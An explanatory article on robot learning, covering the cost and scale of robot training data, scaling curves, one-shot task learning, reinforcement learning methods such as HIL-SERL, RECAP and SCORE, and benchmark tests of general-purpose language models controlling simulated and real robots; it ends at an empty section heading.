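Robot data is expensive when it comes from the robot itself, and cheaper data leaves out some of what the robot needs.

| Source | Fidelity to the robot | Cost | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High: the robot's own cameras and commands | A robot and an operator for every hour | Thousands of hours in the largest open sets |
| Hand-held grippers and gloves | Moderate: real contact, but no robot arm | A worker and a portable device | Over 13,000 hours in one open set |
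| First-person human video | Low: human hands and no motor commands | A worker and a camera | Tens of thousands of hours |
| Generated demonstrations | Depends on the simulator | $2 to $5 an hour for MolmoBot's data | Limited mainly by computing |
| Deployed robots | High | Low if the robot's work pays for itself | Limited by how many robots are useful |

In *teleoperation*, a person steers the robot remotely. Allshire and colleagues used a two-armed station that costs $8,000, compared with $30,000 for the robot used for AgiBot World, another large data set. Even with cheaper hardware, the operator must still be paid and can produce at most one hour of data per hour of work.

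Hand-held grippers let people record demonstrations without a robot. A worker carries a pair around a kitchen while they record video, movement and sometimes touch. Gloves and exoskeletons can also make a worker move more like a robot. A robot arm may still be unable to follow a path that a person traced easily.

Video needs even less equipment. Understanding AI reports that the start-up Shift offered to clean New York flats for free in May 2026 and planned to sell video from cameras under the brims of its cleaners' caps. Such video contains no robot commands, so software has to estimate how the hands moved. EgoScale, an Nvidia project, first trained a model to predict people's wrist and finger movements. It then used paired recordings of people and robots to transfer what the model had learned to robots, and finished training with robot data that made up less than 1% of the total.

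Deployed robots could record data while doing paid work, and better data would make them more useful. Deepak Pathak of Skild told Understanding AI that collecting data this way is a "chicken-and-egg problem", because a robot needs a good deal of data before anyone will pay for its work.

### How many hours exist

Allshire and colleagues released ABC-130K, the largest open set of teleoperated demonstrations. It contains 134,806 recordings of 195 tasks, and the average recording lasts about a minute and a half. People made the larger open sets without robots. *RxBrain* (2026) describes one of these, RealOmni-Open, which was recorded with hand-held grippers. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a machine-written summary of a research paper, describes another, a corpus of first-person video. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) covers medical robots.

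| Open data set | Hours | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Open-HumanWAM-50K | 50,000 | People, on first-person video |
| RealOmni-Open | Over 13,000 | People using hand-held grippers |
| ABC-130K | 3,553 | Two-armed robot |
| AgiBot World | About 3,000 | Two-armed robot |
| Open-H-Embodiment | 780 | Mostly surgical robots; 86 hours are simulated |
| MolmoAct2 two-arm set | 720 | Two-armed robot |
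| Galaxea Open-World | Over 500 | Mobile robot |
| DROID | 350 | One-armed robot in over 500 scenes |
| BridgeData V2 | About 100 | One-armed robot |
| Open X-Embodiment | Counted in recordings: over 1 million | Many types of robot |
| RoboMIND 2.0 | Counted in recordings: 310,000 | Several two-armed robots |

The seven robot data sets whose size is reported in hours total about 9,000 hours, or roughly one year of continuous recording. Open X-Embodiment can't simply be added to this total because it combines other data sets, including BridgeData V2 and DROID. Allshire and colleagues also find the collection hard to use because its quality varies and it describes actions inconsistently. Cleaning reduces the usable total further. *MM-ABC* (2026) pooled 12 data sets covering 17 types of robot and had 5,166 hours left after cleaning.

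Companies report much larger collections, but they do the counting themselves, and outsiders can't inspect the recordings.

| Unreleased data | Hours claimed | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | Over 500,000 | Physical work in homes, warehouses and factories |
| Skild AI | 100,000, part of a larger pool | A filtered selection of its training data |
| Nvidia's EgoScale | 20,000 | People, on first-person video |
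| Physical Intelligence's π0 | Over 10,000 | Real robots |
| Allshire and colleagues' internal set | 7,000 | Real robots |

Generalist is an American start-up that trains general robot models. Li Yuan (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, reports that the company's data had passed 500,000 hours by April 2026. That is about 140 times the size of ABC-130K, but the two datasets aren't equivalent, because Generalist's recordings include people working with hand-held grippers.

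### What more data buys

A *scaling law* is a curve fitted to results at several sizes of data set or model. Yuke Zhu, who leads the Nvidia team behind EgoScale, described one at a robotics conference in June 2026, as 陈 (2026), in *UT Austin朱玉可：人形机器人的数据困局怎么破？*, reports. When his team increased the human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, performance followed an almost perfect log-linear curve:

performance = a + b · log(hours).

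On such a curve, every doubling of the data brings the same improvement. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours multiplies the data by 20, so an equal further improvement would take 400,000 hours. Open-HumanWAM found the same kind of curve for pretraining on up to 50,000 hours, with success measured in simulation.

Skild AI's *Introducing S1* compared two models trained on the same recordings with the same amount of computing, using between 1,000 and 100,000 hours of data. One model received a written instruction, the other a demonstration. At 1,000 hours, the model given written instructions did better on familiar tasks, completing 53% of steps compared with 43%. At 100,000 hours, it completed only 9% of steps in unfamiliar tasks, while the model given demonstrations completed 66%. More data therefore helped far more when the model also had a precise description of the task.

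Other company results don't isolate the effect of data. Generalist reports that GEN-1, its April 2026 model, raised average success on simple tasks from 64% to 99% with one hour of robot data per task, but the company changed its algorithms as well as its data between models.

The curve also depends on what researchers measure. Across the policies that Allshire and colleagues trained, a standard test loss did not predict success on the real robot, and in one case the loss got worse while the robot improved. The distance between predicted and demonstrated actions predicted success better.

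More varied data can help more than a larger volume of data, depending on the kind of variety. In 2024, Fanqi Lin and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations and found that success in new places rose roughly as a power law with the number of environments and objects. Once they had enough demonstrations for each environment or object, further ones added little. In the MolmoBot experiments, by contrast, extra demonstrations helped but extra simulated rooms hardly did. Lin's team trained single-task policies without a vision-language model, so those policies lacked the knowledge of ordinary images that may have helped MolmoBot cope with new rooms.

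Allshire and colleagues found that pretraining on their 7,000 hours of internal data worked better than pretraining on 3,500 hours of public data for all four precise tasks they tried, including putting a cap on a pen. The larger set may also have been more varied, so this result doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more variety.

### The 100,000-year gap

In 2025 the roboticist Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that robots face a "100,000-year data gap", based on the time one person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. Llama 3's training data gives a similar figure. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which would take a person about 89,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without sleep. The open robot datasets in the table total one year of data, and Generalist's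 half a million hours total 57 years.

The estimate compares unlike quantities. An hour of reading covers 14,400 words, while an hour of data from Allshire's robot contains 108,000 sets of joint commands and the accompanying images. Most of those commands barely differ from the ones before, so an hour of robot data could hold more or less useful information than an hour of reading. No one knows whether a robot needs as much experience as Llama 3 needed text. By the same arithmetic, a person would need only about 1,800 years to read the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 was trained on in 2020.

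Robots can also record in parallel, so ten thousand of them working day and night would produce 100,000 years of data in ten years. Robot models can learn from existing data too. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on web images and text, open robot data, and its own recordings from eight kinds of robot.

The shortage is still real. Ten thousand robots can record for ten years only if someone has a use for them. Goldberg proposes combining learning with conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to deploy, so that they can then collect data at work. If the log-linear curves continue, going from Generalist's 57 years of data to 100,000 would take fewer than 11 doublings, each bringing no more improvement than the last. The number of years gives a sense of how far robot data lags behind language-model data, but we can't use it to predict when robots will become capable.

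### Learning a task from one demonstration

In August 2026, two companies claimed that large models now needed only one demonstration of a *new* task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that keeps the last 30 seconds of video and other sensor data in memory. An engineer places a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, usually recorded with hand-held grippers, in that memory, and the robot then attempts the task without any change to the network. This is *in-context learning*, the ability that lets a language model continue a pattern from an example in its prompt.

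Across 10 short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money from a wallet, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten small training updates on five minutes of data (about 50 demonstrations) per task, it succeeded 83% of the time. Generalist did not publish the number of trials. Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva* notes that WIRED journalists who watched the robots found them inconsistent, and that the company agreed. Li Yuan reports that Ted Xiao, a researcher who worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, called this ability a "holy grail" of robotics and GEN-1.5 the best result so far.

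Generalist says it did not train the model for this ability or prepare the training data for the test tasks. But it also says the process is closer to reminding the model "of something it nearly knows". The ten updates changed the network's parameters by less than 0.15%, which fits that description. With nearly 1.9 million recorded scenes, it is hard to show that any simple task is entirely new.

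Skild AI deliberately trained S1 for this ability. During training, the model could tell which task to do only from a demonstration, which could come from a different room or a different body. S1 then attempted four tasks that Skild AI says were absent from its training, including potting a plant and cooking a pancake, each from one video. The tasks lasted up to ten minutes. S1 began potting the plant 11 minutes after the team started recording the demonstration.

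The 66% success rate in Skild AI's comparison is for single steps, and people stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt every step. If steps failed independently and nobody helped, the robot would finish a ten-step task about 1.6% of the time. S1 sometimes retries after a mistake, so its actual rate could be higher, but Skild AI gives no success rate for whole tasks and no trial counts. Its 66% therefore can't be compared with Generalist's 59%, which is the success rate for complete but much shorter tasks.

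Skild AI also found that its language-guided model needed about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match what S1 did with one, and that it reached 86% with 2,000. A company that needs a robot for one unchanging job would still do better to record the 2,000. A single demonstration is more useful where the job changes often and somebody is nearby to deal with failures.

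## Reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained robot policy

Even with 2,000 demonstrations of a new task, Skild AI's language-guided model reached only 86%. One likely reason is that imitation trains a policy to copy the operator's actions, whether or not copying them helps with the task. Suppose a robot has to put a peg into a hole with 1 millimetre of clearance. A 2-millimetre deviation from the demonstrated path is harmless halfway across the table, but at the hole it makes the attempt fail. A loss that measures only the distance from the demonstrated action penalises both errors equally.

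Operators also give imperfect demonstrations. *RM-RL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that people steering a robot remotely struggle to achieve consistent millimetre accuracy. They also pause and hesitate, and a policy trained on their recordings learns to do the same. An imitation policy can at best perform as well as its demonstrations, according to *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025).

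A policy trained with a reward for finishing the task can outperform the operators who demonstrated it. With a reward of 1 on completion and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, success after 200 steps has a discounted value of 0.13 at the start, compared with 0.37 for success after 100 steps. Training therefore favours the quicker method, even if no operator worked at that pace. The demonstrations supply the first successes that training needs when the reward comes only on completion.

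### Practising on the physical robot

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained robot arms to fit a timing belt, assemble an IKEA shelf, flip an object in a pan and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. Their system, HIL-SERL, uses camera images and learns each task separately.

An operator first records 20 to 30 demonstrations with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that moves in every direction. HIL-SERL stores these separately from the robot's own attempts and doesn't train a complete imitation policy on them. The learning algorithm, which reuses old data as SAC does, draws half of every training batch from each store, so the few known successes keep influencing training as failures accumulate. With 25 demonstrations and 500 attempts of similar length, each demonstrated step appears in training 20 times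 as often as a step from an attempt.

The operator watches the robot practise and takes over when it needs help. The algorithm trains on these corrections too, but doesn't simply copy them, as DAgger would. Its critic estimates how likely each action is to lead to success, so the policy can learn to do better than a clumsy correction. An earlier version of the system, SERL, used demonstrations but no corrections. Luo and colleagues found that corrections were crucial on the harder tasks.

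The reward is sparse and comes from a success detector, a classifier that the team trains for each task beforehand.

After each attempt, someone or something has to restore the scene. If an attempt takes 10 seconds and the reset takes 20, the robot practises for 20 minutes in every hour. HIL-SERL gets more variety from each reset by starting the gripper at a random position. The policy measures the gripper's position from that starting point, so moving the gripper has the same effect as moving the target. The objects still have to go back where they were. Some researchers train a second policy to do this, but As and colleagues reset their robots by hand and call learning without manual resets an open research area.

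The robot also has to explore without breaking anything. In tasks that involve contact, HIL-SERL's low-level controller makes the arm behave like a spring attached to a target position, and limits how far ahead of the arm the target can move. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 1 centimetre, for example, a gripper driven into the table by a random command would press on it with about 10 newtons. Engineers can add a separate filter that blocks unsafe commands.

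Each task took 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the robot, and almost all the policies ended with near-perfect success rates. On average, they succeeded twice as often as imitation policies trained on the same amount of human data and finished 1.8 times as fast. But an operator has to be present throughout, and each new task requires new demonstrations, a new classifier and another training session.

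Much of the later work tries to make better use of the operator's time. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts from 20 demonstrations per task and shapes the critic's estimates around the actions people chose. It covers five tasks, including precision assembly and handling soft objects. Other methods apply human corrections to large vision-language-action models. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes two of them: ConRFT, which combines behaviour cloning with a critic, and HAPO, which uses interventions to steer the model away from unwanted movements. It objects that such methods use reinforcement learning for the whole task, including the easy approach to the object, and do not explicitly handle changes in the camera image.

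Chen and colleagues' robot places a cell plate, a shallow laboratory tray, on a shelf. The policy chooses only a small correction to the position where the gripper picks up the plate, and the arm then follows a planned path. The robot tries several corrections from similar starting positions, and the one that brings the plate closest to its target becomes the label for all of them. Supervised training can then reuse each trial many times. The team reports that accuracy improved by 53% in position and 20% in rotation. However, the policy makes only one decision per attempt, so it never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes.

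### When practice makes a policy worse

A policy trained in simulation can also continue learning on hardware, but it may forget what it has already learned. In more than 100 training runs on three real robots, As and colleagues studied this problem. An arm had to lift a cube using camera images, a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow joystick commands, and a model race car had to park. All three policies had been trained in simulation with soft actor-critic (SAC). On hardware, the arm found the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car overshot its parking place.

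When the team simply let SAC continue, performance often collapsed. The critic had learned its estimates under the simulator's physics, and some were too high for the real world. The policy shifted towards these overrated actions, which took the robot into states where the critic's estimates were even less accurate.

As and colleagues analyse this "downward spiral" as a race between the critic and the policy. Let e be the critic's error when the robot's new data arrives, and q the fraction of that error left after one critic update. If the critic makes M updates before the policy changes, the distortion in the policy's update is at most

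β · c · q^M · e,

where β is the policy's learning rate and c is its sensitivity to errors in the critic. With q = 0.9, 90% of the error remains after one critic update, but only 12% remains after 20.

The researchers therefore updated the policy once for every 20 critic updates and lowered its learning rate. Without these changes, none of the three robots improved. The researchers also trained on simulated data at first, then gradually replaced it with real data. Where simulated data wasn't available, they ran the unchanged policy for 5 to 20 attempts to collect real examples before learning began. This warm start helped the Go1 and the car, but the arm did well without it. All the robots learned faster when they reused data from earlier real-world runs.

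The arm reached an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes, including resets. The Go1's result is weaker evidence about correcting a simulator, because the researchers had restricted its simulated training to a narrow range of speeds to leave it something to learn. Each experiment had only three repetitions, though published work on physical robots often has none.

### Learning only from recordings

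*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, which can include failures that plain imitation would copy. The policy doesn't act during training, so training needs no resets and doesn't put hardware at risk, but the critic's overestimates are harder to correct.

Suppose the recordings show a gripper squeezing a paper cup with forces of 1 to 3 newtons, and that the cup slipped less often when the grip was firmer. A critic trained on them may extend the trend and give its highest score to 10 newtons, which would crush the cup. A robot that could practise would try this, fail, and lower its estimate, but an offline learner trains only on the recordings, so it never receives that result.

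Random errors have the same effect, because the policy favors the action with the highest estimate. If ten untried actions would each succeed half the time, and the critic's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.65 on average. The policy picks the action with that estimate, although it would succeed only 50% of the time. The error then spreads to earlier actions, because the critic values each action using its estimate for the next state.

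*Conservative Q-learning*, which Chen and colleagues cite as an advance in stability, lowers the critic's scores for actions missing from the data. This makes the policy less likely to choose them, including some that would have worked. Another remedy is to restrict the policy to actions that the data supports.

### RECAP: learning which actions helped

Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence developed RECAP, a method for training a large VLA on its own experience. They first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. For each new task, they repeated the following cycle.

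1. The robot attempts the task. People record whether it succeeds and sometimes take over to correct it.
2. A second network, the *value function*, trains on all the data so far. It learns to predict from the camera images and the instruction how many steps remain until success.
3. The value function labels each recorded action as good or bad, and the VLA trains on all of them with the label as an extra input.
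4. When the robot next works, engineers set the label to "good".

The labels come from the advantage. Suppose the reward is −1 per step and the value function predicts that 300 steps remain, then 50 steps later predicts 220. The advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction and its action gets a good label. If the robot had fumbled and the second prediction had been 290, the advantage would have been −40.

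To see how the label changes behaviour, suppose that the recordings show the robot opening a carton from the left half the time and from the right half the time. The value function marks 80% of the left-hand attempts as good, and 40% of the right-hand ones. The share of good examples that start from the left is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67.

When prompted for a good action, the policy will therefore start from the left about 67% of the time. New attempts and labels can shift this percentage further in the next cycle.

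*ExToken* (2026) classifies RECAP as offline reinforcement learning because each round of training uses stored data. RECAP avoids most of the overvaluation problem because its value function learns from the outcomes of actual attempts and the VLA learns only recorded actions, so neither network has to estimate the value of an untried movement. Amin and colleagues accept that a critic like SAC's could in principle extract more from old data, but they found their simpler estimate very reliable. RECAP also avoids the policy-gradient formula, which needs the probability of each action. A VLA that refines random noise into a movement doesn't readily provide that probability.

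On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. The company ran these tests itself. The practical value of halving failures depends on the initial failure rate. A robot that fails 20% of the time instead of 40% still needs constant supervision, while a drop from 4% to 2% might let one person look after twice as many machines.

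### SCORE: refining a real-world policy in simulation

A policy can practice in simulation without anyone resetting the scene and without breaking a robot, but it can learn to exploit errors in the simulated physics. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* with an arm reaching for a light bulb behind a barrier that the simulator leaves out. Real-world demonstrations show slow routes around the barrier, but unrestricted training in simulation finds the direct route, which in reality leads into the barrier.

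Engineers can penalise the policy for moving away from the demonstrated behaviour. This keeps the arm clear of the barrier, but a strong penalty also preserves the slow movements. Yu and colleagues' SCORE method restricts the policy to actions that the original policy can produce in a given situation, known as its *support*, but lets it change how often it chooses each one. If the original policy takes a quick, safe route in 5% of attempts, SCORE can make the new policy take that route every time.

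The base policy turns random noise z into a movement, as a VLA's action head does. SCORE leaves the base policy unchanged and trains a small steering network to choose z instead of drawing it at random. The resulting action is

a = base policy(o, z) + r,

where o is the robot's observation and r is a small correction, also chosen by the steering network. Without r, every action would lie within the base policy's support. With it, the restriction is looser and the movement can be more precise.

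Yu and colleagues recorded 890 demonstrations of eight tasks with a multi-fingered hand on a robot arm. They scanned each real scene to build a simulated copy, varied its physics at random, and trained the steering network with PPO. The reward came almost entirely from completing the task, with small penalties for fast or abrupt movement. They then ran the policy on the real robot without further training. The table gives average success over the eight tasks.

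| Policy | Restriction during training | In simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | No further training | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| FPO | None | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| RialTo | Penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Residual-RL | Small corrections to the base policy's actions | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE without corrections | Only actions in the support | 76.1% | 79.2% |
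| SCORE | Actions in the support, with small corrections | 76.2% | 89.9% |

FPO is the clearest example of the problem with unrestricted training. In simulation, it pushed a ball into a goal in 91% of attempts by striking the table hard and trapping the ball in a way that only the simulator's contact physics allowed. On the robot, it succeeded in 20% of attempts. SCORE succeeded at the same task in 50% of attempts in simulation and 60% on the robot.

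The simulator varied the physics and starting positions widely, while several of the real tests used a narrower range. The credit card that the robot had to pick up, for instance, was always in the same place. SCORE's higher real-world scores therefore do not mean that reality was easier to learn. Each task had between 8 and 24 real trials. Across all tasks, the base policy succeeded in 53 of 121 trials and SCORE in 110, a difference too large to put down to chance. SCORE also took 36.8% fewer steps than the base policy, while Residual-RL was 19% faster.

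SCORE can't produce a movement that the base policy lacks. Steering a policy that had learned to grasp bottles raised its success at picking up a carrot from 22% to 67%, because the policy already sometimes pinched bottles by the neck. Steering failed for a policy trained on cups, which never pinched anything.

The best demonstrations for SCORE may therefore differ from the best ones for imitation. Yu and colleagues trained two base policies to pick up a cube, on data sets of equal size. One data set contained only good grasps, while the other also included deliberate misses and drops followed by a recovery. Before SCORE, the two policies performed equally well. After SCORE, the policy trained only on good grasps succeeded 40% of the time, and the one also trained on recoveries succeeded every time.

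### Will robots follow language models?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder argues that robot training will repeat the history of language models. Developers first trained those models to imitate huge amounts of web text, then to imitate better examples, and then used reinforcement learning. Imitation had left the models prone to confident guesses, because a plausible guess often resembles the right answer. Reinforcement learning scored complete attempts, so a model scored higher when it detected its own mistakes.

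Vedder places robotics between the first two stages and expects imitation learning to leave robots with a reliability problem. Companies now address this with human corrections, which he considers untenable if people have to provide them for every new task. He has "a high degree of confidence" that the solution is reinforcement learning in reconstructions of real scenes, using conventional physics simulators rather than world models learned from video.

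*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that reinforcement learning requires both a result that is easy to check and the ability to run many attempts at once in identical copies of the same situation. Developers can copy a folder of code a thousand times, but they can't do that with a real kitchen. They can with a simulated one. The Decoder reports that Jim Fan of Nvidia lists time, wear, safety and resets as the limits on learning with real robots, and a simulator eases all four. World Labs made a commercial bet on simulation in July 2026, when the simulation company SceniX joined it.

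But the comparison with language models is limited, because a language model practising programming runs real code and is tested on the actual task, whereas a robot folding a simulated shirt practises on an approximation. Paxton (2026), introducing an episode of the podcast RoboPapers, writes that reinforcement learning has yet to produce strong results in handling objects because the tasks are so hard to simulate accurately. SCORE's results make that judgement look too severe, at least for rigid objects such as bottles, plates and cards. Learned world models might simulate cloth better, but *World-Gymnast* (2026) acknowledges that they can hallucinate, so it is unclear whether their physics is more realistic than a conventional simulator's.

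The strongest case for learning on hardware is that nobody has to model anything, because the robot practises with the actual shirt, milk or rubber belt. Robots trained with RECAP and HIL-SERL improved at tasks involving cloth, liquids and a flexible belt, which rigid-body simulators handle worst. The robot also learns the quirks of its own motors and workplace, an advantage that USC RASC's *From Generalists to Specialists* emphasises. More broadly, As and colleagues argue that a robot which stops learning at deployment can never overcome the errors in its simulator and recordings. For a single task, two hours of practice may also take less labour than building and tuning an accurate simulation.

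That last advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows. A thousand tasks would take HIL-SERL 1,000 to 2,500 hours of supervised practice, while a simulated scene can be used for many tasks and run on any number of processors. Vedder's forecast therefore depends largely on how easily engineers can reconstruct scenes and whether simulators get better at modelling soft materials and liquids. No published comparison has tested both approaches with the same base policy, tasks and amount of human labour. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reports that roboticists at the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning were still divided over how to reach general-purpose robots.

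The two approaches also work in sequence. As and colleagues first trained their arm to find and approach the cube in simulation, where mistakes do no damage. The arm then needed only ten minutes on hardware to learn the grasp, which the simulator had modelled inaccurately.

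## General-purpose language models that control robots

Engineers trained all the policies described so far specifically to move robots. In 2026, researchers also got robots to do simple jobs with general-purpose language models, which companies sell mainly for writing, programming and operating computers. These models can read camera images and are far larger than ordinary robot policies. Understanding Robots puts the largest vision-language-action models (VLAs) in wide use at about 15 billion parameters, compared with estimates in the trillions for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The size of general-purpose models gives them broad knowledge but makes them slow, so much depends on how engineers connect them to the robot.

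### Three ways to connect a model to a robot

In the oldest arrangement, the language model chooses the steps and another controller carries them out. Google's SayCan worked this way in 2022. Its language model could select fetching a rag as the first step in cleaning up a spill, but other software had to control the robot as it picked up the rag.

HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech, is a recent example. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid first scans an unfamiliar kitchen, and the system builds a simulated copy to keep track of where things are. Astra then chooses among five skills, such as grasping or opening a drawer, and specifies where to use them. A gaming laptop calculates the arm movements. If the hand misses, the robot tries another grip or repositions itself, and if that fails, Astra makes a new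 plan. The team has demonstrated two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. The robot stands still while Astra is processing.

In the second arrangement, the model writes a program that controls the robot. A program for a robot dog might turn it left until a red ball appears in the middle of the camera image, then walk it forward until the ball fills a quarter of the image. The program can check the camera many times a second without calling the model again. Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw* traces the idea to a 2022 paper that called it "code as policy". It also quotes Ken Goldberg, who hopes such programs can combine the reliability of conventional engineering with the wider range of VLAs.

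In the third arrangement, the model itself determines where the gripper should go. Robocurve, a company that evaluates robot models, tests them this way on a pair of real robot arms. According to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), the model receives images from three cameras and the current state of the arms at each step. It outputs three coordinates and three angles for each gripper, and how far to open it.

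Ordinary software then performs *inverse kinematics*, the calculation of joint angles that put the gripper in the requested position. For an arm that moves in a plane and has two 30-centimetre segments, the elbow's bend θ depends on the distance r from shoulder to gripper:

cos θ = (r² − 30² − 30²) / (2 · 30 · 30).

If the model outputs a target point 30 centimetres from the shoulder, cos θ is −0.5, so the elbow has to bend 120 degrees from straight. The model doesn't need the segment lengths as input, so the same model is easier to use with different arms.

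### Why other controllers keep the robot upright

A walking robot, unlike an arm bolted to a table, may fall while it waits for a model's next command. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve general models for Anthropic and estimated that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The models issued 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, even without extended reasoning.

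The researchers therefore paused the simulator while each model generated its next command. Even so, no model got a simulated G1 humanoid to stand up from the floor. Huxiu describes a later demonstration in which Astra made a simulated four-legged robot walk by setting its joint positions directly. About five seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, with the simulation paused for each call.

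The models did better when they wrote code. Several wrote Python controllers that balanced a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2 for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test required. Berman and colleagues also let the models design reinforcement learning runs, in which they chose the reward and the network, then trained with PPO for up to four hours. Newer models could train the Go2 to stand this way, but none succeeded with the humanoid.

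The models navigated best when they used a pretrained walking policy. They sent it a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, and the policy controlled the legs. On eleven simulated navigation tasks, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100. The models often lost track of where the robot was. Giving them a compass reading improved results in every configuration, while most changes to the camera view made little difference.

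The models showed similar weaknesses when controlling a physical Go2. One model detected a small bin ahead but wrongly placed it to the left of the robot's path, so the robot walked straight into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. None of the models could guide the robot through a full lap of the office corridors.

### From 5.5% to 19 successes in 20

Berman and colleagues tested whether language models could directly control a robot arm on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and it replied with the next movement. Each model attempted every task five times. Mythos Preview did best, succeeding in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%), and several models never succeeded. Understanding Robots reports that MolmoAct, a specialised VLA, scored 86% on the same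 benchmark.

The models struggled partly because they had trouble judging where things were. On ten of the tasks, the researchers gave them a cursor to move over the gripper's camera image to find out what was there and how far away it was. Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% across 50 attempts.

The researchers also let the models supervise MolmoAct by accepting, changing or replacing each movement it proposed. On the standard tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview overruled MolmoAct too often, including when the proposed movement would have worked. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete by itself, some of the stronger models succeeded a few times.

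Two months later, Robocurve tested whether models could use its real robot arms to put a red block in a bowl. Its co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 5% of attempts and Astra in 95%. Huxiu reports that Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 in 8 of 20, so Anthropic's models had also improved considerably. The 95% can't be compared directly with the 5.5% on LIBERO, which is an average over 40 simulated tasks.

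Astra did much worse when it had to fit a round puzzle piece into its recess, succeeding only twice in 20 attempts. It usually found the piece, grasped its knob and carried it to the right place, but rarely managed to insert it. Specialised policies, such as those produced with HIL-SERL, have done much better at such precise work after training on the actual task.

Astra also briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of models built for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that the benchmark's simulated part has 42 tasks, some of which depend heavily on general knowledge. In one, the robot must arrange number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra excelled at the tasks that relied on general knowledge but struggled with precise movements, while the strongest specialised models showed the opposite pattern. With a couple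 more precision tasks, another model could have ranked first. RoboDojo has since separated systems like Astra from VLAs and world models in its simulation rankings.

General-purpose models were also slow. In August, Robocurve had found that Claude Opus 5 could remove a sheet of paper covering a bowl and put a block in the bowl. Understanding Robots reports that this took Claude seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model.

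### Better results from the same model

A model controlling an arm spends most of its time working out the next command, so software that needs fewer commands can save a lot of time. Robocurve tested this by asking Astra to stand three bottles upright with real arms. In one of two versions of the test, Astra could adjust the speed of its movements and send several commands at once, using tools that Robocurve developed with OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex. Both versions had the same limit on calls to the model. Laurente-Ticong reports the results in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

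| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median completion time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of running the model, per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Including failed attempts, each success cost about $329 with the original controls, 26 times the $12.72 it cost with the modified ones. Even the lower figure is far more than it would cost to pay a person to stand up three bottles. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, but the savings in time and money are large. Because control software can make this much difference, it is risky to compare the scores of two models that used different control software.

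### Household tasks for a simulated humanoid

In November 2026, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis published AA-Robotics-Sim, a test that combines planning with writing code. The company's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes how nine models controlled a simulated G1 robot that had a head camera and three-fingered hands. The models wrote and ran their own programs, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced.

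Each model practised each of the ten tasks five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, starting each time from those same files. The scenes varied in room, lighting, layout and details such as the melody to play on a toy piano. A complete success earned 100 points and partial progress earned fewer. The final score was the average over all 100 attempts.

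GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. Astra completed the task in 61 of 100 attempts and averaged about 26 points on the other 39, so its score includes partial credit and is higher than its completion rate. The original GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1, which suggests rapid progress since September.

Results varied widely between tasks. All nine models walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt without moving a package on the way, and most could usually play the whole melody. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

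Grasping was the main difficulty. Laurente-Ticong reports that every time a robot put a box on a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, despite a warning in their instructions that it was fragile. Because simulations of cloth and finger contact are limited, some of these failures may not occur on a real robot, and success with simulated laundry would not prove that a model could load real laundry.

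### What these results say about robot data

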